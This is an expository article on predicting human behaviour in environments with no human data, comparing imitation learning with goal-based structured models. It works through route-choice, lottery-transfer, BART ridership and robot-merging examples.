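# Predicting People in Environments Where No Human Data Exist

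## The problem and the two kinds of human model

A human model is a procedure that predicts what a person will do in a given situation. A self-driving car needs one to judge whether the driver behind will brake, and a transport planner needs one to estimate how many commuters will use a line that does not exist yet. Researchers in robotics, economics and psychology build human models in two main ways. Imitation learning fits a flexible model, usually a neural network, to recorded human actions until the model reproduces them. Structured modelling starts with an explicit theory of how people decide, most often that they pursue goals, and fits only a few quantities from data.

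*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) reports that imitating recorded behavior is effective when data are abundant and new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones, and it lists highway driving among the successes. Prediction is harder in a target environment, a new setting from which no human data are available. Situations there are out of distribution, meaning that they come from a different source or range than the training data. Many predictions then fit all the recorded data, and the choice among them depends on the learner's inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer some predictions over others before it has seen data that would decide between them. A structured model has much of its bias written down as a theory, while a neural network's bias comes from its architecture and training procedure, which engineers seldom choose with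 human decisions in mind.

### Why the data are missing

Human data may be missing because the place is new, as when a delivery robot arrives in a station whose passengers no camera has tracked, or because the task is new, as with a game invented last week. The problem is more difficult when only the machine is new. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction) (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) points out that real training data for a self-driving car would come from people driving in response to other people. The car needs to know how people will respond to the car. Recordings made before the launch can't show this, because the behavior does not exist yet.

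A modeler may lack human data from the target environment only, or may have no human data at all. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes both conditions. If the modeler already knows what people are trying to achieve, a structured model of the kind studied in that paper needs no human data before deployment. If the modeler does not know the goal, but it has a simple form, a small amount of behavior from other environments may be enough to infer it. Most of the evidence concerns the first condition, because an imitation model needs human data to learn from and so can be compared with a structured model only when data exist from some environment.

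### Copying recorded behavior

The term imitation learning has widened over the years. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) defines it as acquiring a policy (a rule that maps situations to actions) by observing and imitating proficient agents, who may be human or not. Here the agents are always people. The simplest version, behavior cloning, is ordinary supervised learning. As Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, set it out, the modeler collects recorded situations $s_i$ and the actions $a_i$ that the expert took in them, and picks from some class $\Pi$ the policy that disagrees with the record least often:

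$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_i \mathbb{1}\{\pi(s_i) \neq a_i\}$$

Small errors compound over a sequence of decisions. Suppose the cloned model picks the wrong action in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the situations that people met in the training data. If errors were independent, a prediction running for $T$ steps would contain about $\varepsilon T$ of them. But each predicted action helps determine the next situation. A wrong action at step $t$ can put the model in a situation that no recorded person met, and in the worst case it is wrong at all of the remaining $T - t$ steps. Summing $\varepsilon(T-t)$ over all the steps gives roughly $\varepsilon T^2/2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, there would be 0.1 errors on average if they were independent and about 5 if they compounded in the worst case. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and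 Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general bound, an extra loss of at most $\varepsilon T^2$, and cite problems in which the loss does grow with the square of $T$.

Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger. It runs the learned policy, collects the expert's choice of action in the situations the policy reaches, adds these to the data and retrains. If the expert can recover quickly from a mistake, the total error grows only in proportion to $T$. DAgger is little help in a new environment, because it needs a person to consult there.

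Later theory shows that error can grow more slowly than quadratically in some settings, but faster in others. Foster and colleagues showed that cloning can achieve linear growth when the expert is deterministic, the same parameters are used at every step, and training uses a logarithmic loss, which penalizes a model according to how little probability it gave to the action taken. If the total payoff also stays within a fixed range, the dependence on $T$ can vanish. For experts whose choices are partly random, as people's are, quadratic growth is unavoidable without further conditions. The guarantees also assume that $\Pi$ contains the expert's true policy and that the model is tested in the same environment where the demonstrations were collected. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes, in reviewing earlier work, that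 compounding looks fairly benign when actions are discrete. But for continuous actions, such as choosing a steering angle or walking speed, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the physical system is stable.

Planning with a human model makes the problem worse because the machine searches for the plan that scores best according to the model. It therefore tends to steer toward situations where the model predicts a convenient human response, including those where the prediction is wrong. Swamy and colleagues give this as a reason a predictor with low test error can still fail once a robot acts on it.

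### Assuming that people pursue goals

A reward function assigns a number to each outcome, and a goal-based model assumes that the person is trying to make that number high. Sometimes the task supplies the function, as when players of a cooking game get points for delivering soup. Otherwise the modeler can use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behavior. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) posed the problem for optimal behavior. A planning-based predictor infers what people want, then computes the actions that would achieve it in the new environment. Modelers hope that people's goals stay the same when their surroundings change, even if their habits don't.

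People do not always choose the best option, so most models of this family add noise. The usual form is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose better options exponentially more often than worse ones:

$$P(\text{option}) \propto \exp(\beta \times \text{reward})$$

Dividing each option's exponential by the sum of the exponentials for all the options gives the probability that it is chosen. The number $\beta$ sets how reliably people pick the better option. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains, choice is completely random at $\beta = 0$ and becomes always optimal as $\beta$ goes to infinity. Only differences in reward affect the probabilities, and an option whose reward is higher by $d$ is $e^{\beta d}$ times as likely to be chosen.

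Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, trace the formula to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce's choice axiom, under which each option has a positive desirability and people choose it in proportion to that desirability. Making desirability an exponential function of reward yields Boltzmann's form. The odds between two options therefore do not depend on which other options are available. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026), which calls the formula the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning, counts this independence in the formula's favor as a design choice. But it can be a poor description of how people choose. Bobu and colleagues asked people online to pick a path around an obstacle on a grid. When there were two equally short paths, 47.5% of people went left. A separate group saw the same left path beside three similar paths on the right. Boltzmann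 rationality predicts that the left share should drop to 23%, because it treats each path on the right as a separate option, but 41% still went left. Although this group had only 37 people, the gap is statistically significant, and it suggests that people lump similar paths together.

The formula also fails when someone errs in the same direction every time. Laidlaw and Dragan imagine a person who takes a slightly longer route to work four days in a row. Given a fixed reward for short routes, Boltzmann rationality still predicts that the shortest route is the most likely on day five, because it treats each day's detour as an independent random error. Their own model instead assigns probabilities to whole policies. Both of the formula's failures are cases of misspecification, a mismatch between a model's assumptions and how people actually decide.

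A structured human model does not have to use rewards. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) presents ROTE, a method that observes a person or agent and infers a computer program to represent their behavior. Without relearning, the inferred programs were less accurate in new but similar environments, though still more accurate than the baseline methods. A structured model does need limits on what it can fit. Laidlaw and Dragan warn that a reward function flexible enough to express anything turns the method back into imitation learning, with the same need for data.

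### Two routes to the station

Suppose a town has two routes to its station. Route A takes 10 minutes, route B takes 12, and 88% of people take A. Let the reward be minus the travel time, so that the only quantity left to fit is $\beta$. The odds in favor of A are 0.88 to 0.12, or about 7.3, and $e^2$ is about 7.4, so a two-minute advantage fits $\beta = 1$ per minute. Now roadworks raise A to 15 minutes. A is three minutes worse than B, and the structured model predicts

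$$P(A) = \frac{e^{-15}}{e^{-15} + e^{-12}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{3}} \approx 0.05$$

A cloned model that learned only the shares still predicts 88%. Adding the travel times as inputs would not necessarily correct the prediction, because every training example has the same pair of times. The data therefore don't show how the share changes with travel times, and the model's prediction for the roadworks depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

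The old data support the 5% prediction no better than the 88%, though most readers will favor the 5%. People may like A because it runs along the river, and not mind a few minutes either way. To allow for both motives, let $w$ be the weight of each minute saved and $k$ the appeal of A apart from time. Before the roadworks, the log odds of choosing A were $2w + k$, which must equal 2 to match the recorded share. Any value of $w$ fits the old data exactly if $k = 2 - 2w$. After the roadworks, the log odds are $k - 3w$, or $2 - 5w$. The predicted share is therefore 5% if people care only about time ($w = 1$), 88% if they care only about the river ($w = 0$), and 50% if $w = 0.4$.

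Slightly more varied records would have helped. On a day when A took 11 minutes, the time-only reading predicts a share of 73% and the river-only reading 88%, so records from a few hundred commuters would show which is closer. Without records from such a day, any prediction for the roadworks rests on an assumption, which the modeler either states or leaves to the software.

### Past behavior does not fix future behavior

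Several theorems show that the problem in the route example persists even when the observer has unlimited data from the old environment.

One source of doubt is what people believe. Commuters who have not heard about the roadworks will take A as before, however much they hate delay. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an observer who knows an agent's goal but not its beliefs about cause and effect. The paper is about AI agents, but its main argument assumes only that the agent maximizes expected utility according to some internal model of the world. In its example, a medical system chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. The system could have either of two internal models, which agree on every frequency anyone could observe. Then the patients start to take a second drug, which holds their blood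 pressure at one level. Under one model, the new treatment now succeeds with probability 0.8 and the alternative with 0.2. Under the other, the new treatment succeeds with probability 0.4 and the alternative with 0.8, so the system's best choice depends on which model it has.

However, the same paper shows that past behavior can sometimes rule out particular choices in the new environment. This is easier when the condition that the change imposes was already common in the old data. Observing the agent in several environments narrows the possibilities further. But if the observer and the agent know only which variables will change, but not how, past behavior rules out no choices.

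Rewards are a separate source of doubt, even for an agent who follows the Boltzmann formula exactly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a reward function learned in one environment is not guaranteed to produce correct behavior in another where actions lead to outcomes with different probabilities, however small the difference. Suppose route A has a level crossing whose barrier is down half the time. A commuter who scores every trip at −10 behaves exactly like one who scores an open barrier at +990 and a closed one at −1010, since both average −10. If the barrier is open 51% of the time, the second commuter's average rises to +10, while the first's stays at −10. The second commuter is implausible, but we have to assume that, because the records of past trips can't show it. The theorem concerns the worst case,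 and a modest restriction, such as letting the reward depend only on minutes traveled, rules out this example.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) goes further by dropping the assumption that people plan well. It splits a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns wants into actions, biases included. Any reward function then fits any behavior, given a suitable planner. The same behavior could come from a person who competently pursues what they want, one who wants nothing and simply acts as they do, or one who wants the exact opposite and is perfectly bad at getting it. The paper argues that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this problem. When simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program, the degenerate explanations are among the simplest available, and reversing both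 the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the program's length. Choosing among these explanations therefore requires something beyond observation, which the paper calls a normative assumption.

Modeling a person with both their wants and their planning reversed doesn't affect predictions, because the two reversals cancel and the model gives the same actions in every environment. The same mistake would be disastrous in a machine meant to help people get what they want. The explanation that a person merely acts as they do can make predictions wrong, because it carries old habits unchanged into the new environment. In the route example, this is the cloned model, which still predicts 88% on A.

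### Covariate shift and model shift

Whether an assumption helps also depends on what has changed. Under covariate shift, the situations change but people would respond to any given situation as before. The roadworks are an example, provided the commuters' tastes have not changed. Under model shift, people respond differently to the same situations. Suppose the routes in a second town also take 10 and 12 minutes, but only 60% of people choose A. The structured model and the cloned one would both predict 88%, which is wrong by 28 percentage points.

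*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) compares the two kinds of model using lotteries. Suppose someone considers an even chance of 10 or nothing to be worth a sure 3. An expected-utility model, which weighs a person's utility for each prize by its probability, can fit that observation exactly, and so can a decision tree, a machine-learning model that sorts cases by yes-or-no questions. If another person values the same lottery at 4, both models predict 3 and make the same error. Now suppose a person values a new lottery, with a one-in-ten chance of 20 and otherwise 10, at 11. The expected-utility model predicts just under 11. The tree, fitted to only one observation, predicts 3 again, even though the new lottery always pays at least 10.

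The line between the two shifts depends partly on what the modeler records. If the data list which routes were open but not how long they took, the roadworks look like a model shift, because drivers split differently between the same two routes. Adding travel time to the data makes the change a covariate shift, which a theory about time can handle. In practice, moving to a new environment usually involves both shifts. Drivers in another country meet unfamiliar junctions, and they may also leave smaller gaps at junctions that look familiar. A good theory of driving can help with the new layouts, but for the smaller gaps the modeler needs either local data or a theory of how drivers differ between countries.

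## Economic choices: lotteries and a railway not yet built

Economists in many countries have asked people what a lottery is worth to them, in nearly the same form each time. A researcher can therefore fit a human model to one group's answers and test it on another's, as if the second group's answers did not exist yet. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, the source of the lottery example above, does this for 44 groups. Wu (2026), in *Computational Methods in Economics*, presents the newest version of the study, which Wu wrote with Isaiah Andrews, Drew Fudenberg, Lihua Lei and Annie Liang.

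### Four models of what a lottery is worth

A person's certainty equivalent for a lottery is the sure payment they consider as good as the lottery. In the earlier example it was $3 for an even chance of $10 or nothing. The study takes certainty equivalents from 14 papers in experimental economics, whose participants form 44 subject pools. One paper surveyed 30 countries and supplies 30 of the pools. A pool contains between 72 and 8,906 answers, about 2,750 on average. Every lottery has two prizes, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and a probability $p$ of winning the first. The models have to predict the certainty equivalent from those three numbers.

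Two of the models are structured. The study's version of the expected-utility model has one number to fit, $\eta$, which measures caution. For lotteries without losses, and as long as $\eta$ is not exactly 1, the predicted certainty equivalent is

$$\left(p\,z_1^{1-\eta} + (1-p)\,z_2^{1-\eta}\right)^{1/(1-\eta)}$$

At $\eta = 0$ this is the lottery's average payout, and it falls as $\eta$ rises.

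Cumulative prospect theory is looser. It lets people value losses differently from gains, and lets them act as if the probabilities were not the stated ones. In place of $p$ it uses a weight

$$w(p) = \frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}}$$

With $\delta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, a 10% chance gets a weight of 25% and a 90% chance a weight of 75%, so people give too much weight to unlikely outcomes and too little to nearly certain ones. Two more parameters set how quickly the value of money levels off, one for gains and one for losses, so there are four parameters to fit.

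The other two models are general-purpose algorithms that assume nothing about risk, and economists often call them black boxes. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random resample of the data. Each tree predicts the average answer among the training lotteries it groups with the new one, so the forest cannot predict a value outside the range of answers in the training data. Kernel regression relies mostly on the training lotteries that resemble the new one. If the new lottery is unlike any of them, the prediction moves toward zero.

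### Three measures of transfer

The simplest measure is transfer error, which is how far off, in dollars, a model fitted to one pool typically is when it predicts the answers in another. But people in some pools disagree more among themselves, and no model could predict those pools well. Normalized transfer error therefore divides transfer error by the smallest error that any of the candidate models achieves when fitted to the target pool. Wu renames this measure transfer shortfall. Transfer deterioration instead divides transfer error by the error that the same model would have had if fitted to the target pool.

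Suppose a forest trained on answers from Peru misses Japanese answers by $12. A forest trained on the Japanese answers would miss by $5, and the best of the four models would miss by $4. The Peruvian forest's normalized transfer error is then 3 (12/4), and its deterioration is 2.4 (12/5). Normalized transfer error is useful for choosing between models. Deterioration measures how much local data would help someone who has already decided to use a forest, but it can mislead about quality because a model that is equally bad everywhere has a deterioration near 1.

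With 44 pools, there are 44 × 43 = 1,892 ways to train on one and test on another. The study computes the error for each pair and uses the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which contains 90% of these errors, as a forecast for a pool that nobody has sampled yet. A new pool would add 88 pairs. The guarantee assumes the worst case, in which the errors for all 88 fall outside the range, so the range covers the error in a new pool with a probability of at least 0.9 × 1,892/1,980, or 86%. The 2023 version of the paper gives 81% for the same ranges because its proof gave a looser bound. Both figures assume that new pools come from the same process as the old ones.

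### Results within and between pools

Both black boxes beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 pools when trained and tested on separate answers from the same pool. The margin was small, especially over prospect theory. The order changed when the training and test answers came from different pools. The last three columns of the table give the 86% ranges.

| Model | Average error within a pool, relative to the forest | Transfer error (dollars) | Normalized transfer error | Transfer deterioration |
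|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.21 | 2.56 to 16.41 | 1.04 to 2.14 | 1.00 to 1.30 |
| Prospect theory | 1.06 | 2.46 to 15.99 | 1.02 to 2.62 | 1.00 to 1.82 |
| Random forest | 1.00 | 2.71 to 31.39 | 1.02 to 6.42 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
| Kernel regression | about 1 | 2.75 to 33.62 | 1.02 to 5.33 | 1.01 to 5.29 |

The models' transfer errors are nearly the same at the lower end, so any of them can transfer well if the two pools happen to suit it, but they differ at the upper end. In one transfer in twenty, the forest's error was more than 6.42 times the best achievable, compared with 2.62 times for prospect theory. Expected utility had the lowest figure of the four at this upper end, although it was the least accurate within a pool.

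The gap between the two models is smaller in a typical transfer. The forest beat prospect theory in about 35% of the pairs, and in many others the two had similar errors. But the forest's error was sometimes much larger, and in the most extreme pair it was 32.8 times as large as prospect theory's. Prospect theory rarely did much worse than the forest, so the main reason to choose it for a place without data is to avoid a very large error.

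New pools may not resemble the old ones, because experimenters choose where to run their studies. The study therefore repeats the comparison, treating some pools as more likely targets than others, and looks for the weighting that makes each model's errors largest. At every limit on the weights, the upper half of prospect theory's worst-case errors stays below that of the forest.

### New people or new lotteries

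Overfitting is one possible explanation, since a flexible algorithm may learn local quirks that don't hold elsewhere. In the study's example from the housing market, homes in neighborhoods with an above-average share of Chinese residents sell at a 2.2% discount if the house number ends in 4 and at a 2.5% premium if it ends in 8. A forest could learn a similar pattern from people who prefer certain digits in lottery prizes, then apply it to people who don't. The economic models have no parameter for digits, so they could not learn such a pattern.

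The 30 national pools allow a test of this explanation. In 29 of them, people valued the same 28 lotteries, and in the other, Colombia, they valued 24 of the 28. (The 2023 version gives 27 and 23 lotteries.) With only these pools, the ranges for transfer error were indistinguishable across the models. The ranges for the two ratio measures still differed, but much less than before. If overfitting were the main problem, the black boxes should have overfitted to the national pools too.

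The study then held the people fixed and changed the lotteries. It pooled the answers from all 30 countries and treated each of the 24 shared lotteries as a separate environment, so a model trained on one lottery had to predict another. The economic models did much better than the black boxes, by a wider margin than in the original comparison. However, this test puts a forest at a disadvantage, because a forest trained on one lottery can only predict the same number for every lottery. The study also tried training on three or five lotteries, but that still gives a forest few distinct cases to learn from.

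These results suggest that covariate shift is the main source of the gap. When every pool contains the same lotteries, an algorithm can memorize an answer for each one, and its answers will be off by however much the new people differ from the old. The economic models are off by about as much, for the same reason. When the lotteries change, a model has to use choices in the old lotteries to predict choices in the new ones. Prospect theory has a formula for relating them, while a random forest has to infer the relation from the lotteries in its training data.

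The headline gap probably understates the gap on unfamiliar lotteries. Thirty of the 44 pools share their lotteries, so 870 of the 1,892 train-and-test pairs involve almost no new ones. The black boxes again transferred worse when the study treated each of the 14 papers as a single pool, which removes those pairs.

The study also tested whether the lotteries alone could predict which model would be more accurate. It gave an algorithm summary statistics of the training and test lotteries, such as the average prize and the spread of the probabilities, but none of the answers. The algorithm predicted the ratio of the forest's error to prospect theory's with 70% less squared error than a constant guess. Knowing only whether the larger prize varied in the training pool removed about a third of the error. A forest cannot learn how the larger prize affects a lottery's value from a pool where that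 prize never varies. For transfers from the three such pools, the predicted ratio was 5.47, compared with 1.43 for the rest.

Training on three pools instead of one narrowed the gap, mainly because the forest's errors varied less. This fits the same explanation, since three pools usually cover more kinds of lottery than a single pool does.

Flexibility may still play a part, but the economic models are not especially rigid either. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes a test in which researchers fitted prospect theory to randomly generated patterns of answers. On a scale where 0 means that a model can match any pattern and 1 means that it does no better than a simple baseline, prospect theory scored 0.28 for two-prize lotteries, so it could have fitted many patterns that people do not show. Its good fit within a pool is therefore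 weak evidence for the theory, and its performance on unfamiliar lotteries is a better test.

### What the theory contributes in one example

The small example from the previous section shows where the advantage comes from, although the published arithmetic needs a correction. The known answer is $3 for an even chance of $10 or nothing, and the new lottery pays $20 with probability 0.1 and otherwise $10. Fitting the expected-utility formula to the first answer requires

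$$0.5 \times 10^{1-\eta} = 3^{1-\eta}, \qquad \text{so} \quad 1-\eta = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln (10/3)} \approx 0.576$$

and $\eta$ is about 0.42. Both versions of the study print 0.64, which would make the first lottery worth only $1.46. With the corrected value, the prediction for the new lottery is

$$\left(0.1 \times 20^{0.576} + 0.9 \times 10^{0.576}\right)^{1/0.576} \approx 10.87$$

The observed value was 11, and the decision tree predicted 3.

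The slip hardly affects the result, because 0.64 gives a prediction of 10.81. Any permitted value of $\eta$ would have predicted fairly well, because the new lottery pays at least $10 and averages $11, and a cautious expected-utility maximizer must value it between the two. The value fitted to the first answer therefore hardly matters here. The theory predicts better than the tree because it rules out valuing a lottery below its worst prize, which the tree's design allows.

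A modeler could add such a rule to a black box, but the study used plain black boxes with default settings. This was a reasonable choice, since tuning them within the training pool made transfer worse, but the defaults also affect the predictions. Kernel regression measured the similarity of two lotteries as $\exp(-d^2/3)$, where $d$ is the distance between them. If the prizes are entered in dollars, two lotteries whose top prizes differ by $5 have a similarity of about 0.0002, and a lottery with unfamiliar prizes gets a prediction close to zero. The results cover only two off-the-shelf algorithms trained on one to three pools. A network trained on thousands of different lotteries would have a much easier problem.

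### Thousands of gambles, and theory as an ingredient

For *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected choices13k, a dataset of how people recruited online chose between pairs of gambles in about 13,000 problems. Liang explains that one of their approaches kept the outline of the economic theories but used neural networks to learn how utility depends on money and how people weight probabilities. The network with probability weights predicted new choices slightly better than the one without. It also predicted them better than prospect theory with the usual formulas.

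choices13k contains so many problems that there are few gaps between its gambles, which should reduce much of the covariate shift. Having many problems does not help if other people would answer the same problems differently. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, compared choices13k with data from laboratory studies and found that networks trained on one dataset did poorly on the other. The datasets differed most clearly on problems where one gamble is plainly better, for example because it offers the same chances of larger prizes. On these problems, the online participants in choices13k split more evenly between the two gambles than the laboratory participants did.

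Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online participants were choosing more noisily than the laboratory participants. Suppose that 90% of people in a laboratory pick the better gamble, and that online participants would do the same except that 40% of them click at random. The online share is then 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%. A network trained on the online data learns the 74% without separating random clicking from how people weigh gambles. To test their idea, the researchers added a model of decision noise to a network trained on laboratory choices. The combined model predicted choices13k better than every other model that had not been trained on that dataset. Adding a simple account of inattention thus corrected much of a model shift, but the researchers knew what to add only because they had data from both settings.

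Behavioral theories can also serve as inputs to a machine-learning model. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports an open tournament for predicting choices between gambles. The best predictions came from machine-learning systems that were given the forecasts and concepts of behavioral theories along with the prizes and probabilities. The most useful theories drew on basic properties of how people and animals learn, such as relying on small samples of experience, rather than on mainstream ideas about deviations from rational choice.

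This kind of hybrid should carry over better than a bare algorithm. A decision tree that splits on whether the top prize exceeds $20 learns nothing useful about prizes of $500. But a split on whether a theory favors the first gamble still makes sense at $500, because the theory's predictions extend to larger prizes. The tree then only has to learn when to follow the theory and when to correct it. Whether that works in practice depends on the corrections, which may themselves apply only near the training data. Wu mentions the approach but leaves its transfer performance to future work.

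A third way to combine the two is to use theory to generate training data. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* trains a neural network first on data simulated from a structural model, then adjusts it using real data. In option pricing, the resulting network substantially outperformed both the structural model and purely data-driven ones. This order of training suits environments with few records, because the network relies on the theory where real data are missing. If the target environment has no records at all, however, the method can correct the theory only in ways learned from data collected elsewhere.

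### Forecasting riders for BART

Researchers can test a transfer thousands of times with lottery experiments, but a transport planner usually gets one attempt. In the early 1970s, the San Francisco Bay Area was about to open a new railway, Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), and nobody had yet chosen whether to commute on it. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* cites the case as a typical use of economic models, but notes that its own forecast intervals would not normally apply, because the periods before and after a new policy are unlikely to be interchangeable samples. An interval for such a forecast would require a collection of earlier forecasts and their outcomes.

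The economist Daniel McFadden and his colleagues surveyed 771 commuters in 1972, before BART was available to them, and modeled how they traveled to work with a multinomial logit, which is the Boltzmann formula again. The reward, $V$, is a weighted sum of the trip's cost relative to the commuter's wage, the minutes spent riding, walking and waiting, and some other characteristics. They estimated the weights from the survey. Kenneth Train, who worked on the project, reproduces them in the textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009). A minute of walking, for instance, deterred commuters as much as 2.7 minutes on a bus.

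A model that had learned only the shares of commuters using car, carpool and bus could not predict how many would take a train. The logit model describes each way of traveling by its times and costs, so the team could calculate $V$ for a BART trip and add BART to the list of options. The forecast assumes that commuters dislike a minute of travel as much on the new system as on the old, and that anything else they like or dislike about trains resembles a preference they had already revealed about other modes.

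McFadden's Nobel lecture, *Economic Choices* (2001), compares the predictions with the choices of 631 commuters after BART had opened. The model predicted that 6.3% would use BART, and 6.2% did. The official forecast had been 15%. For the other modes the predictions were also close:

| Mode | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% |
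| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% |

The BART prediction was this close partly by luck, as McFadden acknowledged. Its standard error was 2.5 percentage points, so a result of 4% or 9% would not have been surprising. But even a result of 9% would have been much closer to his prediction than to the official forecast of 15%.

The model was less accurate about individuals. On average it had given the 39 commuters who took BART a 29% chance of doing so, and everyone else a chance of about 5%. It separated likely riders from unlikely ones, but most of its predicted ridership came from people who did not ride. These errors are acceptable when planning a railway because they cancel in the total, but they would not cancel for a robot that has to predict the person in front of it.

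The model also made one large mistake that doesn't appear in the table. The team had originally included walking to a BART station as a separate option, and according to Train, the model overpredicted the number of people who would do it by a factor of twelve. The 6.3% includes only riders who reached the station by bus or car. The researchers later found that walking to a BART station was a different experience from walking to a bus stop, even for the same time and distance. The walks in the old data were to bus stops, and the model had no variable for what lay along the way. So the first assumption held well enough for time on board but not for time spent walking, and no one could have known this from the 1972 survey.

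The formula's independence assumption may also have reduced accuracy. If commuters regard a train and a bus as similar, BART should take riders mainly from buses, as the online path-choosing experiment would suggest. The logit formula instead lowers the probabilities of each person's existing options by the same proportion, so it would predict too many people on buses and too few in cars. The errors in the table are in that direction, but all of them are smaller than their standard errors.

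### Cash transfers in a new country

Conditional cash transfers pay poor families to do something for their children, usually to send them to school. A government considering a program has no record of how its own citizens would respond, but it may have a household survey, and other countries have run experiments. A structural model can treat the payment as a reduction in what a family gives up when a child goes to school instead of working. Families' past choices between school and work can then help predict how they would respond to a payment that none of them has been offered.

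Gechter, Samii and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Ex Ante Counterfactual Predictions Using Ex Post Causal Inference*, used experiments from some countries and pre-program data from the country of interest to recommend who should receive transfers. They then judged the recommendations by the results of an actual experiment in that country. Liang reports that structural models gave better recommendations than black-box methods in the new contexts. Liang, who co-wrote the lottery study, considers the two results evidence that economic models capture structure that generalizes, but adds that more empirical work is needed to establish how broadly.

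The two studies measure different things. The lottery study penalizes every dollar of error, while a policy recommendation can still be right despite quite large errors if they don't change which policy looks best. A model that overstated every payment scheme's effect on attendance by ten percentage points would still pick the right scheme if all the schemes cost the same.

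## Merging in front of a simulated driver

A robot car's plan affects the driver behind it, whereas McFadden's forecast had no effect on how commuters traveled. Swamy and colleagues used a small driving simulation to compare several ways of learning to predict the driver's response.

The road has three lanes. The robot car starts in the middle lane, ahead of a simulated driver in the middle or left lane. Two trucks farther ahead occupy the middle and right lanes. The robot can move into the left lane in front of the driver, who will slow down to make room, or it can let the driver pass and merge behind. Merging in front earns more reward because the robot makes faster progress.

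The researchers chose this task because the robot's best plan depends on how the driver responds. In an earlier version, the robot came up from behind and tried to get the driver to change lanes. Even bad models mostly predicted that the driver would move aside, so they still led to the right plan. The merging task separates good models from bad ones more clearly, but it also favors any model that starts with a theory of how drivers react to each other.

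### Five ways to learn

The simulated driver minimizes a weighted sum of five penalties for being close to the other car, being close to a lane edge, making slow progress, accelerating or turning too sharply, and leaving the road. The researchers tuned the weights by hand until the driving looked natural. At each step, the simulated driver receives the robot's planned movements $\mathbf{u}_R$, computes its own best movements $\mathbf{u}_H$ over the next five steps, and carries out only the first.

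The structured model has the same form. Swamy and colleagues call it a theory of mind, a psychologist's term for a set of assumptions about how someone else decides:

$$\mathbf{u}_H^*(\mathbf{u}_R;\theta)=\arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_H} R_H(\mathbf{u}_H,\mathbf{u}_R;\theta)$$

Here $R_H$ is the driver's total reward and $\theta$ contains the weights, which inverse reinforcement learning estimates from recorded driving. The robot then looks for the plan that earns it the most reward $R_R$, given the predicted response:

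$$\mathbf{u}_R^*=\arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_R} R_R\big(\mathbf{u}_R,\mathbf{u}_H^*(\mathbf{u}_R;\theta)\big)$$

The model assumes that the driver can read the robot's mind. No real driver can, but the simulated one does.

The second method keeps the planner and replaces $\mathbf{u}_H^*$ with a neural network that predicts the driver's plan from the recent movements of both cars, their current positions and the robot's plan. The network and the structured model learn from the same recordings, in which the driver travels near a car moving at constant speed.

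The third method repeatedly retrains this network on the robot's own encounters with the driver, much as DAgger does. The fourth adds recordings of how the driver responds when the robot drives optimally. To make these recordings, the researchers let the robot plan with the true model of the driver, which a real robot would not have. They included this idealized method because recordings of people merging in front of each other might sometimes supply similar data.

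The fifth method is model-free, meaning it has no human model. An algorithm called PPO tries actions and adjusts the robot's policy toward those that earned more reward.

### Why the network never learned to merge

Before any of this training, the researchers gave the structured model and the network recordings of the simulated driver alone on the road. The two then predicted nearly the same path for the driver, but the robot already did better with the structured model because its predictions changed more when the robot's plan changed. The network's prediction hardly changed, because the driver in its recordings had never reacted to anyone. The planner therefore found no plan that would make the driver yield, and the robot waited. The structured model includes a penalty for being close to another car, so it predicted that the driver would slow down if the robot pulled in front.

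Recordings of a person driving alone can't show how much that person minds a near miss, so the structured model's weight on the near-miss penalty presumably came from its starting value. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the structured model would have done no better than the network if it had started from a different value and the recordings had shown no influence. Its advantage came from someone's correct assumption that drivers avoid collisions.

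Recordings of the driver near the constant-speed car improved the structured model further, but not the network. In these recordings, the other car affects the driver only mildly. The structured model can extrapolate from a slight reaction at a distance to a strong one close up because the same penalty produces both, whereas the network had no such link between them.

Retraining the network on the robot's own encounters also failed. Suppose that waiting is worth 4 points, a successful merge 10 and a failed one −50. Merging is then worthwhile only if the driver yields more than 90% of the time. The driver would in fact yield 98% of the time, which makes merging worth 8.8 points on average, but the network predicts a 10% chance of yielding. So the robot waits, the driver passes, and the new recording matches the network's prediction. A thousand more encounters like this would not correct the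 error, because the robot never tries to merge and so never records the driver yielding.

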